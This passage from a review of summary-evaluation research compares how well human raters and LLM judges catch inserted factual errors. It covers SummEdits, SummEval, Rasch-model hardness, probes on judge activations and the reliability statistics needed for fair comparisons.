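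3. The same annotator labels each version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers discarded the borderline versions, about 6% of the total.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of LLM judges that work from checklists, reproduces a SummEdits item. In a chat, Ann asks Mike to buy butter. Mike agrees and asks whether they have milk, and Ann finds some in the fridge. An edited summary in which Ann asks Mike to "fetch" butter is consistent with the chat, but one in which she asks for ghee is inconsistent, as is one with unsalted butter and no milk in the fridge. Like changing David Meadwell to David Marshall, the ghee edit replaces one noun and leaves a fluent sentence.

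The finished benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten fields, and 63% of them are inconsistent. The researchers hired two professional annotators at $20 an hour and checked part of the work themselves. The labelling took about 150 hours, or roughly a minute and a half per summary.

To estimate human performance, Laban and colleagues used the summaries that more than one annotator had labelled, at least a fifth of each field. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent ones that a rater labels correctly. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for five of the fields and for the whole benchmark:

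| Field | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the unedited summary | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Chats | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| US bills | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Scenes from Shakespeare | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Company earnings calls | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| All ten fields | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

GPT-4 did much better than the other nine LLMs. GPT-3.5 came second with 71.3%. The best specialised metric, which generates questions and compares the answers from the summary with those from the document, scored 65.7%, and most of the LLMs did worse than that.

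### What the human estimate measures

Laban and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 scored about 8 points below people, but the people had just read and approved the unedited summary. When GPT-4 also received the unedited summary, it came within two points of the estimated human score. On the Shakespeare scenes, its score rose by 12 points, which almost closed the gap. Most of the human lead may therefore have come from knowing what the summary said before the edit. A developer who checks new summaries has no approved version to compare them with.

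*LongNovel* (2026) also shows that people can spot inserted errors well when they have a clean version to compare with the altered one. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserted false details into summaries of novels. Two annotators then checked 204 summaries by comparing altered and clean versions with the source, and their agreement on which ones contained false details was 0.90. Finding such errors without the clean version would presumably take far more work because novels are long.

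The SummEdits estimate also measures agreement among annotators more than detection of errors, because the correct labels come from the same annotators. If they all miss a false edit, the benchmark labels it consistent and counts all their answers as correct. Discarding the borderline versions also favors people over models, because it removes the cases that people found hard but keeps those that only models found hard.

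The 90.9% estimate may be too low in one respect, because it may count some borderline answers as mistakes. Without the borderline cases, the annotators' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.92. With this mix of labels, that means they gave the same answer about 96% of the time. The human lead over GPT-4 in 2023 was between 2 and 14 points, depending on how one treats the borderline answers and whether GPT-4 sees the unedited summary.

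The human estimate is also not broken down by type of error. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 93% for inserted negations and 87% for invented facts, but 82% for changed entities and 81% for words replaced with their opposites. People might find the same errors hard to notice, or they might notice changed entities more easily than negations.

People may no longer do better than models on SummEdits. GPT-4 came close to the human estimate in 2023 when it had the same help, and models have improved a great deal since then. Scores for current frontier models are hard to find, and the harder benchmark that Thorat and colleagues derived from SummEdits compares only automatic judges.

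### Flawed answers to general questions

Two other studies gave deliberately flawed texts to both people and LLMs, though neither used summaries. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had people and LLMs compare pairs of answers to general questions. Some answers had added factual errors or gender-biased content, which should make them less attractive. Others had added fake references or decorative formatting, which shouldn't make them more attractive. People and LLM judges were both vulnerable to these changes, to different degrees, and even the strongest models of the time had considerable biases.

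Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers that contained factual errors, were too short, or had the grammatical mistakes of a language learner. In comparisons, answers with factual errors did better than those that were short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements on different qualities. This improved the LLM's evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

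Asking about accuracy separately is an easy remedy for raters who care too much about style, but it won't help raters who don't know that a fact is wrong. A crowdworker reading an answer about an unfamiliar subject may have to look up each claim, whereas a rater of summaries can check them against the article. These studies are therefore evidence that fluent writing can hide errors from people, but weaker evidence that people would overlook the David Marshall error with the article in front of them.

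### Three minutes for each summary

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024) tested people on summaries without showing them a clean version. The paper is mainly about a tool that helps people check text against a source by highlighting words the source doesn't support, suggesting replacements, and showing the source sentences that support the rest.

GPT-3.5 summarised BBC news articles. Because it made few errors, it was prompted again to insert some. The users had three minutes to find as many errors as they could in each summary. They checked 96 summaries in all, half with the tool's suggestions and half without.

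The users found 62.2% of the wrong words on their own and 79.4% with the tool. Krishna and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but there were only four users, so the figures may not apply well to other people.

The researchers had also chosen those four from 23 candidates because they had the highest F1 scores on a test. Each candidate checked two summaries, one with the tool and one without. Luck could have affected the scores on such a short test, but the 62.2% probably still overstates what an average candidate would find in three minutes.

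Krishna and colleagues measured the share of wrong words that users found, while Thorat and colleagues measured the share of altered summaries that GPT-4o detected (73%), so the results don't show that people are worse than GPT-4o. A user who finds only one of two wrong names in a summary has found half of the errors but would still correctly call the summary inconsistent. The four users may therefore have recognised more than 62% of the faulty summaries. The comparison also lacks their false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much correct text they marked as wrong, or whether the tool made them mark more of it.

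The tool alone was unreliable. In another experiment, annotators checked its suggestions on summaries that eight LLMs had written, with no inserted errors. It found about 40% of the wrong words, and 95% of the words it marked were wrong. On news summaries, it found 55% of the wrong words. These figures may overstate the tool's performance, because the annotators could see its suggestions as they worked, and any error that neither they nor the tool noticed counted as correct text.

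A tool that misses many errors can still help a person who misses different ones. If the tool found 55% of the inserted errors, as it did with real errors in news, and users found 62% of the rest, together they would find about 83%, which is close to the actual result of 79.4%. This estimate is rough because the tool's detection rate on inserted errors could be higher or lower than 55%, but it suggests that users kept looking for errors themselves after seeing the tool's suggestions.

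### Errors behind a "consistent" label

People also miss errors that nobody inserted deliberately. Laban and colleagues found evidence of this in AggreFact, a collection of summaries with human labels for factual consistency. GPT-4 called 101 summaries inconsistent even though people had labeled them consistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 of them correctly identified at least one factual error, so at least 6% of the labels in the sample were wrong.

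SummEval has the same problem. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asked human adjudicators to settle cases in which a GPT or Gemini model disagreed with the original label. The adjudicators decided that the summary contained unsupported content in 73% of the disputes on SummEval and 83% of those on QAGS-C, another set of news summaries. On SummEval, they accepted 74% of the objections that only Gemini had raised but 30% of those that only GPT had raised, so they weren't simply deferring to the models.

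The new labels raised the two models' accuracy on SummEval by about 2 and 4 points, so most of the original labels were not in question. Part of that gain came from the method itself, because the adjudicators reviewed only the disputes. They could correct a label that a model had rejected, but not one that both models had wrongly accepted. They may also have applied a stricter standard, because they tended to choose "hallucination" at any sign of inconsistency. Some of the changed labels could reflect a different view of what counts as an error rather than an error that the original raters missed.

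### Whether raters average or overlook

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest why raters miss such errors. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters instead call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are true.

Most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so the researchers had five open-weight LLM judges rate each sentence as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). They then took the minimum of these ratings, which follows the strict rule because one unsupported sentence makes it 0, and the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If human labels follow the strict rule, they should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean, provided the judges rate sentences accurately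 enough.

The first two columns of figures below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest and most accurate judge. The last two cover summaries that the benchmark labels faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence as false, whether or not they all flagged the same one. An annotator then reviewed the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Reviewed sentences that were false |
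|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other sources | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Mistakes by the judges could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the judges' ratings. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many mistakes the diagnosis can tolerate on each benchmark, and all five judges were below the limit.

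HaluEval has the clearest result but is weak evidence about human raters. Its "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with CNN/DailyMail articles, and they were labeled faithful because they are references, without anyone checking every sentence. Many of their errors are leftover website text. The best evidence is from the part of AggreFact that covers sources other than CNN/DailyMail, where all five judges flagged 40% of the supposedly faithful summaries and the annotator confirmed errors in most of the sentences reviewed. On CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles, all five judges flagged only 2%.

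Although some labels are confirmed to be wrong, the correlations don't show that raters deliberately tolerate a few false sentences. Suppose a rater follows the strict rule but notices each false sentence only 60% of the time. The rater will call a summary faithful 40% of the time if it has one false sentence, 16% if it has two, and about 6% if it has three. These labels depend on how many sentences are false, much as if the rater were averaging. Zhang and colleagues rule out this possibility in their proof by assuming that the number of true sentences completely determines the human label.

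Raters who don't mark a small error may have overlooked it, or they may have noticed it and tolerated it. Raters who tolerate small errors need clearer instructions, but those who overlook them need more time or should label one sentence at a time. Showing raters the false sentence afterwards and asking whether they had noticed it would help to separate the two explanations.

Someone who chooses an LLM judge by its agreement with human raters' labels may end up with one that overlooks the same errors they do.

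### Second thoughts in SummEval

In SummEval's second round of expert ratings, the experts could catch errors they had missed, but they could also see each other's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, perhaps because they noticed more errors or because they moved toward each other's scores.

On a favourable reading, the second round corrected mistakes. The experts reviewed scores that differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, and a gap that large is more likely to come from a slip or a missed error than from a difference in taste. Fabbri and colleagues also encouraged them to discuss contested summaries when necessary. The experts still disagreed most about coherence and relevance, the more subjective criteria. If they had simply copied each other, disagreement should have shrunk equally on every criterion.

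The other reading is that they moved towards their peers, in which case agreement would rise even if the majority had been wrong.

This is a particular concern for missed errors because of the rule for choosing who reviewed a score. Suppose two experts overlook the name David Marshall and give the summary a 5 for consistency, while the third notices it and gives a 2. Under the rule, the third expert is asked to reconsider, because the 2 is more than two points from the other scores and those scores agree. The two who missed the error are not asked, because for each of them the other two scores are far apart. A confident expert would keep the 2 and perhaps start a discussion. A less confident one might raise the score, and the ratings would no longer reflect the error. If the third expert had given a 3, the gap would have been only two points and nobody would have had to reconsider.

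Both things may well have happened. To tell them apart, researchers would need to have some experts review their own scores without seeing anyone else's, and compare the changed scores with known errors. They could also show experts a false score from a colleague, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with Gemini. Without such a test, the rise in agreement doesn't show whether people resist misleading cues better than LLM judges or are just as easily swayed.

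The disputed SummEval labels suggest that the second round left some errors uncorrected. If all three experts miss a false claim and give the summary a 5, their scores agree, so nothing prompts a review.

### Expertise, time and incentives

Experts who read carefully notice faults that crowdworkers miss. SummEval's raters also scored the reference summaries, some of which contain text that doesn't belong. One, about a footballer, ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". The experts gave it an average of 2.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 3.6. A reference about an incident over the Baltic Sea got 1.7 from the experts and 3.4 from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' scores for these two were only slightly below the 3.8 they gave the accurate Queen's Guard summary.

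Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already far better than these crowdworkers at finding factually unacceptable summaries. That comparison used the experts' judgments as the standard, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than the experts.

Some hired annotators do worse than an LLM judge. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases. Both checked whether the summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. GPT-4o matched an expert auditor's labels better than the annotators did on almost every metric, even though the human labels were majority votes over three passes. It was also about 15 times faster. However, the errors occurred naturally rather than being injected, and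 the result depends on one auditor's judgment.

Of the groups of human raters covered here, only the professional annotators in SummEdits were measured as outperforming an LLM judge at detecting inserted errors, and that judge was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Their lead ranged from 4 points on sales calls to 16 points on US bills. GPT-4 closed most of the gap when the prompt included the unedited summary.

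Time probably explains part of the difference between these annotators and Krishna and colleagues' users. The SummEdits annotators spent about a minute and a half per summary, but they read each document once and then judged many versions of the same summary. Laban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 minutes per summary for an earlier benchmark whose annotators could not do this. Krishna and colleagues' users had three minutes to read a new article and check a new summary. None of these studies gave the same people different amounts of time to find the same errors, so we can't tell how many more errors the users would have found in ten minutes.

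Raters' expectations may matter as much. Krishna and colleagues told their users to look for errors and gave them summaries with errors added, and 63% of the summaries in SummEdits are inconsistent. A person who rates ordinary output on several criteria at once, and finds nothing wrong in most of it, has less reason to check every name. In Krishna and colleagues' evaluation, only about 1% of the words in GPT-3.5's summaries were wrong. Detection rates measured when people are told to look for errors are therefore likely to overstate how often raters notice errors in routine rating.

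The SummEdits annotators earned $20 an hour, and SummEval's crowdworkers about $12. Higher pay may have led to more careful work, but almost everything else differed between the studies too. The SummEdits annotators were professionals looking for one kind of fault, while SummEval's crowdworkers scored several summaries at a time on four criteria. A fair test would be to pay similar people different rates for the same task, or to reward them for each real error they found and charge them for each false alarm.

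## What judges find hard and what they detect but do not report

People and LLM judges both miss errors, but not necessarily in the same summaries. If they struggle with different summaries, a developer could send each one to the rater that handles it better, but a high correlation between their scores would hide this opportunity. A wrong score also doesn't show why the judge got it wrong. A judge that gives the David Marshall summary a 5 for consistency may have failed to connect the name with the article, or its internal computation may reflect the mismatch even though its score does not. Changing how the judge arrives at a score can help only in the second case.

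### Separating quality from severity

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, from October 2026, Cong, Hahn and colleagues compared which summaries are hard for people and for LLM judges. They had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, to the human ratings and separately to the LLM ratings. The model predicts each rating from the quality of the summary (θ), the severity of the rater (ρ), the difficulty of getting a high score on the criterion (δ) and the threshold between each score and the next (τ):

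log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

P(c) is the probability that the rater gives the score c. Suppose a summary has quality 2, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 3 for the step from 1 to 2, then 2, 1 and 0 for the later steps. The final 0 means that scores of 4 and 5 are equally likely, and the expected score is 4.2. For a stricter rater with severity 1.5, the expected score is 3.5. In the model, severity accounts for the stricter rater's lower scores, so they don't count as a sign that the summary is hard to judge.

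A residual is the difference between a rater's actual score and the model's expected score. Cong and colleagues average the absolute residuals across raters and call the result residual hardness. Suppose the model's expected score is 4.2 for two raters and 3.5 for a third. If all three give a 4, the hardness is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3. If they give 5, 2 and 4, it is (0.8 + 2.2 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 1.2.

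### Similar rankings, different hard cases

The judges' estimates correlated with human estimates much more strongly for quality than for hardness. The table gives the Spearman correlations, where "larger LLMs" refers to the seven with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Panels compared | Quality | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and crowdworkers with all 17 LLMs | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Experts and crowdworkers with larger LLMs | 0.41 | 0.04 |
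| Experts with larger LLMs | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Leaving out the crowdworkers greatly raises the quality correlation, as expected given that the two human panels barely agree, but it hardly changes the hardness correlation. Knowing which summaries the experts found hard barely helps predict which ones the larger LLMs will find hard.

Noise probably explains some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.09. Each summary's quality estimate rests on 12 expert ratings, three for each criterion, while its hardness on one criterion rests on three. Cong and colleagues report the reliability of the quality estimates (0.86 for the human panel and 0.95 for the LLMs) but not of the hardness estimates. If two groups of experts barely agreed on which summaries were hard, no LLM panel could match either group. Combining the four criteria, which should reduce the noise, raises the hardness correlation for the full panels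 from 0.09 to 0.18. Correlating two halves of the same panel would show how high the hardness correlation could go.

Cong and colleagues also called a case hard if its hardness was above the median for its panel, and compared the criteria:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% | +23.9 points |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% | −22.5 points |
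| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% | −1.4 points |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | −0.1 points |

They suggest that consistency is hard for LLMs because it requires checking claims against the article, and that coherence is hard for people because they apply more varied standards. The consistency gap is 26.2 points between the experts and the larger LLMs alone, so the small models and the crowdworkers don't explain it. But the table can't show that LLMs find consistency harder than people do in absolute terms. About half of each panel's cases count as hard by definition, so a panel with more hard cases on one criterion must have fewer on others.

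A case can also be hard in this sense when raters score it correctly. The model assigns each summary one quality level for all four criteria. Suppose a well-written summary contains an obvious falsehood, and every rater gives it a 2 for consistency and a 5 for everything else. The model predicts a higher consistency score, so the residuals are large even though no rater had trouble scoring the summary. If every rater overlooks the falsehood and gives a 5 for consistency too, the residuals are small and the case counts as easy.

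This problem may affect the LLM panel more. Among people, hardness had correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 with a measure of agreement between raters. Among LLMs, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62, so more of their hardness must come from something other than disagreement. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can reflect a poor fit of the model and may not mean the same thing for both panels. They tried allowing each rater to be stricter on some criteria than on others, but this raised the hardness correlation only to 0.12. That adjustment doesn't help with summaries that are themselves good on one criterion and bad on another.

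Cases that are easy for people and hard for LLMs make up 23% of the total, and these are the useful ones for a developer. Cong and colleagues tried to predict them from the wording and length of the article and summary, the number of digits and negations, and whether the system copies sentences from the article or writes new ones. Given one such case and one other case, the predictor identified which was which 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on relevance, at 72%. The predictor is too weak to be used alone to choose which summaries a person should check.

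### Predicting expert ratings from a judge's activations

Haldar, Cho and colleagues looked inside two judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, from November 2026. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. The researchers tested whether these numbers predict the experts' ratings better than the judge's score does:

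1. Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, with about 27 billion parameters each, rated every SummEval summary on one criterion at a time. The researchers recorded the activations at the last position before the score, in a layer near the end of the model.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, converted the activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one summary.
3. Using 1,280 of the summaries, the researchers selected the features that were active unusually often on summaries that the experts had rated 4 or 5, or on those rated 1 to 3. This left between 42 and 87 features for each judge and criterion.
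4. They fitted a simple regression, called a probe, that predicts the median expert rating from these features, and tested it on the other 320 summaries.

The probe has an advantage over the judge because it was trained on expert ratings and can learn how the experts use the scale. Haldar and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression to the probabilities that the judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5. The table gives agreement with the median expert rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

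| Criterion | Judge | Stated score | Refitted probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Gemma-3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Coherence | Qwen-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | Gemma-3 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | Qwen-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | Gemma-3 | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | Qwen-3.5 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | Gemma-3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
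| Relevance | Qwen-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probe agrees with the experts better than the stated score does in seven of the eight rows, though the two differences on relevance are small enough to be due to chance. On coherence, refitting the probabilities doesn't bring the judges closer to the probe, which suggests the activations contain information about coherence that the score leaves out.

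Fluency shows the largest improvement, but most of it comes from rescaling. Gemma's agreement is 0.98 higher with the probe than with the stated score, and refitting its probabilities alone gives 0.80 of that gain. Gemma's output therefore contained a good deal of information about fluency, but its scores were in the wrong part of the scale.

### Lower-case summaries and the fluency score

The median expert gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency. Gemma matched the experts' score on 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, and when they differed, the judges usually scored lower. But before rounding, both judges' scores correlated positively with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen), so the negative alphas come mainly from harshness, not from a reversed ranking. LLMs aren't harsh raters in general. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a Rasch model to place LLMs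 on a human scale for hate speech and found that all of them were less severe than the median person.

The harshness may come partly from the lower-case text. Under Haldar and colleagues' rubric, a summary can score 5 only if it has no formatting problems "of any kind", and the judge's evaluation steps include checking for capitalisation issues. SummEval's summaries also often have a space before each full stop, as in "outside buckingham palace ."

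The experts may never have had that instruction. Haldar and colleagues write that they gave the judges the same wording as the experts, but they took it from the definition in Fabbri and colleagues' SummEval paper. That paper also shows the screen that both panels used for rating, where fluency is defined only as whether the sentences are "well-written and grammatically correct", with no mention of capitals or formatting. All three experts gave the accurate Queen's Guard summary a 5 although it is entirely in lower case, and they may simply have been following the definition on the screen. Even the paper's stricter definition concerns faults that "make the text difficult to read", a condition that the top level of Haldar and colleagues' rubric leaves out.

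Other researchers' prompts differ on the same point. The fluency prompts in Subasic and colleagues' study and in *SCALES* (2026) list capitalisation errors as faults. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) tells the judge to ignore capitalisation and punctuation. Chehbouni and colleagues say one of their three example prompts uses SummEval's own definition, and that prompt has the wording the raters saw on screen. Two studies can therefore both claim to use SummEval's definition of fluency while giving their judges different tasks.

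Any fluency result on SummEval is hard to interpret without the exact prompt. Before Chaudhary and colleagues added a false rating, Gemini's alpha was −0.48, which may have the same cause, since their prompt paraphrased SummEval's definition. Correlation is less affected by uniform harshness, but it still depends on the prompt. Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's correlation with the experts on fluency was 0.32 with G-Eval's method and 0.48 when they dropped the steps the model had written for itself and let it answer freely.

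Missing capitals also affect perturbation tests. A judge that has already given a summary a 2 for missing capitals has little room to lower the score for an inserted grammatical error. If the language model that inserts the error also restores the capitals, the fluency score could rise.

The lower-case explanation is plausible but untested. The crowdworkers used the same screen as the experts and also had a negative alpha with them on fluency, so a negative value can have other causes. It is also unclear whether every summary is in lower case. Haldar and colleagues say so, but their appendix lists the share of capital letters among the surface properties on which SummEval's systems differ most. If some systems' summaries kept their capitals, a judge that followed the rubric literally would penalise only the lower-case ones, which would distort the ranking as well as the average score. Researchers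 could settle this easily by restoring the capitals and spacing in every summary and scoring both versions with both definitions of fluency.

### What the probes may have learned

A probe that predicts expert ratings may rely on patterns specific to the benchmark rather than on the quality of the summaries. Haldar and colleagues split the summaries at random, so the same articles and systems appear in both the training and the test set. In Fabbri and colleagues' results, two systems average below 4 for fluency and all the others average at least 4.4. A probe could therefore predict many of the low ratings by detecting those two systems' style, without measuring the fluency of any sentence.

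Haldar and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. A probe that used 13 surface features, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases, had an alpha of at most 0.14. They also argue that a probe that recognised systems would predict all four criteria about equally well. But features selected for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four.

Neither argument is strong. The surface probe gave every test summary the same rating on fluency and consistency, so it may have been too crude to pick up a system's style. Systems also have different strengths. One averages 2.4 for coherence and 4.7 for consistency, while another averages 3.6 and 3.4, so a probe that recognised them would have to predict different ratings for each criterion. A better test would train the probe on some systems and test it on the rest.

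It is also unclear what the selected features represent. A public database has automatically written descriptions for most of the ones from Gemma, and the largest recognisable groups concern numbers and computer code. Only a few descriptions, such as "errors and mistakes", clearly relate to judging a summary. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that Gemma detected a particular fault, such as a wrong name.

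The features suggest that the judges' activations distinguish between the criteria to some extent. When the researchers selected Gemma's features separately on two halves of the training data, the overlap averaged 86% for the same criterion and 62% for different ones. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 40%. But the judges' scores don't group the criteria as the experts' scores do. Gemma's coherence and fluency scores agree with each other at an alpha of 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts' scores.

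Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested probes on 50 open-weight judges that chose the better of two answers. In one benchmark, the worse answer is designed to be more attractive. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 46% of the time, while probes on their activations matched them 85%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%, so the probes could have relied largely on length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

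The probes had no advantage on two other tasks where, as on SummEval, the judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Haldar and colleagues' gains may therefore not carry over to other rubrics. Mukherjee and Sitaram also point out that a probe can find information in the activations that the judge never uses for its verdict. To find out what affects the verdict, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

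### Following an inserted error through a judge

In *Beyond Scores* (September 2026), Vasava and Jiang tested judges on summaries with known errors. They used two judges trained specifically for scoring, Themis (8 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus. GPT-4o inserted one error at a time into summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and listed the exact words it had changed. Four kinds of error affect readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, spelling mistakes and changed word or sentence order. The other four affect content: swapped names, changed numbers or dates, pronouns that refer to the wrong person, and negations or opposites. In manual checks, usually 19 or 20 of every 20 pairs of original and altered summaries passed.

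The researchers ran the judge on the clean summary and stored its activations. They then ran it on the altered summary, but replaced the activations at one place in the network with the stored ones, and measured how much of the original rating came back:

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

If the clean summary gets 4.5, the altered one 3.5 and the patched run 4.3, the effect is 0.8, meaning that replacing the activations at that place reversed 80% of the drop in the rating.

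The effect of an altered word moved through the 32 layers of both judges in a similar way. In the first few layers, it was concentrated at the word itself. In the middle layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions carried it to the end of the prompt, where the judge produces its rating. Later layers turned it into a score, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The pattern was much the same on a second collection of news summaries with a more condensed style.

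The two judges also penalised errors differently. Themis typically gave a 2 for a swapped name or an opposite, a 4 for a wrong tense and a 3 for the rest. Prometheus gave a 1 for a swapped name or an opposite and a 4 for most other errors.

Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure that compares the error with its context and then assigns a rating. The results show a route by which an altered word affects the score, but they are weaker evidence that the judge identifies the word as an error. Replacing the activations at the altered word in the first layers is almost the same as putting the original word back, so it should have a large effect. The study also had no harmless edits for comparison. If a synonym that lowered the rating followed the same route, the route would not be specific to errors.

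Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating, because the formula breaks down when the clean and altered ratings are nearly equal. Their results can therefore show how an error lowers a score when it does, but not how often judges miss errors or what happens inside a judge that misses one.

An appendix gives rough evidence about the missed errors. One filter required the judge's probability-weighted rating to change by at least 0.05 points, and only about 50 to 70% of the content errors and 25 to 40% of the readability errors passed it. These figures aren't detection rates, because the filter would also pass errors that raised the rating, and a change of 0.05 points is far too small for most users to notice. Some readability errors may have failed the filter for a good reason, since the example ratings in Prometheus's prompt concern only accuracy and completeness.

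To find errors that a judge detects but doesn't report, researchers would have to study the pairs that Vasava and Jiang discarded. They could train a probe on the judge's activations to tell clean summaries from altered ones, then test it on new articles where the judge gave both versions the same score. If the probe could pick out summaries with swapped names but not those with harmless synonyms, the activations would contain information about the error that the score didn't reflect.

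Such a test requires access to the model's activations, so only the developers could run it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Outside researchers can run it only on open-weight models. The largest judges in the three studies of summaries have about 27 billion parameters and are well below the frontier.

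## What statistics a fair comparison needs

An LLM judge is as robust as a human rater if it misses no more of the inserted errors and marks down no more of the harmless edits. Most studies report correlations, but to support a claim of equal robustness, researchers need to have people and judges rate the same altered texts, use enough texts to measure the difference in these two error rates, and set a limit in advance on how much worse the judge may be.

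An invented example shows why a correlation isn't enough. Suppose a judge gives the same score as the expert to every summary except the 5% that contain a wrong name. The expert takes a point off those summaries and the judge takes off nothing. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of one point and the wrong names are spread evenly over good and bad summaries, the correlation is still 0.98, even though the judge's detection rate is zero.

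### How high a correlation can go

Xiao and colleagues' MetricEval framework sets out four properties of a good metric. Two concern random error. A metric has stability if its score stays the same when it runs again, and consistency if the score doesn't depend heavily on which articles are in the test. The other two concern validity. A metric has concurrent validity if its score tracks an established measure, and construct validity if the score reflects the quality the metric is named after.

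In this framework, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Random error in either set of scores limits how closely the two can correlate:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of judge × reliability of human ratings)

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* puts the upper limit on agreement with SummEval's experts at 0.85 for relevance, 0.89 for coherence, 0.94 for fluency and 0.98 for consistency, for a judge with no random error. The largest judge in that study reached only 0.43 to 0.61, so noise in the expert ratings explains little of the shortfall. The true limits are probably somewhat lower, because the experts had seen each other's scores and so look more reliable than three independent raters would. A judge's own noise also lowers the limit, so a judge with a reliability of 0.8 could reach at most 0.80 on coherence.

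Reliability also indicates how large a difference between two systems must be to be meaningful. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). For METEOR, one of the older metrics, Xiao and colleagues get 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07, and conclude that a smaller difference is of limited interest. That threshold is too low because both systems' scores contain error. The difference has a standard error of about 0.10, so it would need to be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level.

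Their results on construct validity also show the limits of correlation. Across 17 sets of summaries, G-Eval's coherence score had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with expert ratings of both fluency and relevance, but 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence. The difference could be due to chance with so few systems, and systems that write coherently often write fluently too. A perturbation that damages only coherence separates coherence from fluency much better.

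### Agreement where people disagree

An overall agreement figure can make a judge look better than it is if people disagree about many of the texts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, divided SummEval's summaries by how well the three experts agreed. These are their values of Krippendorff's alpha for coherence, with each judge compared with the median expert:

| Summaries | Experts with each other | G-Eval | Mistral Large 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
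|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| All three experts gave the same score (12%) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| All three gave different scores (21%) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

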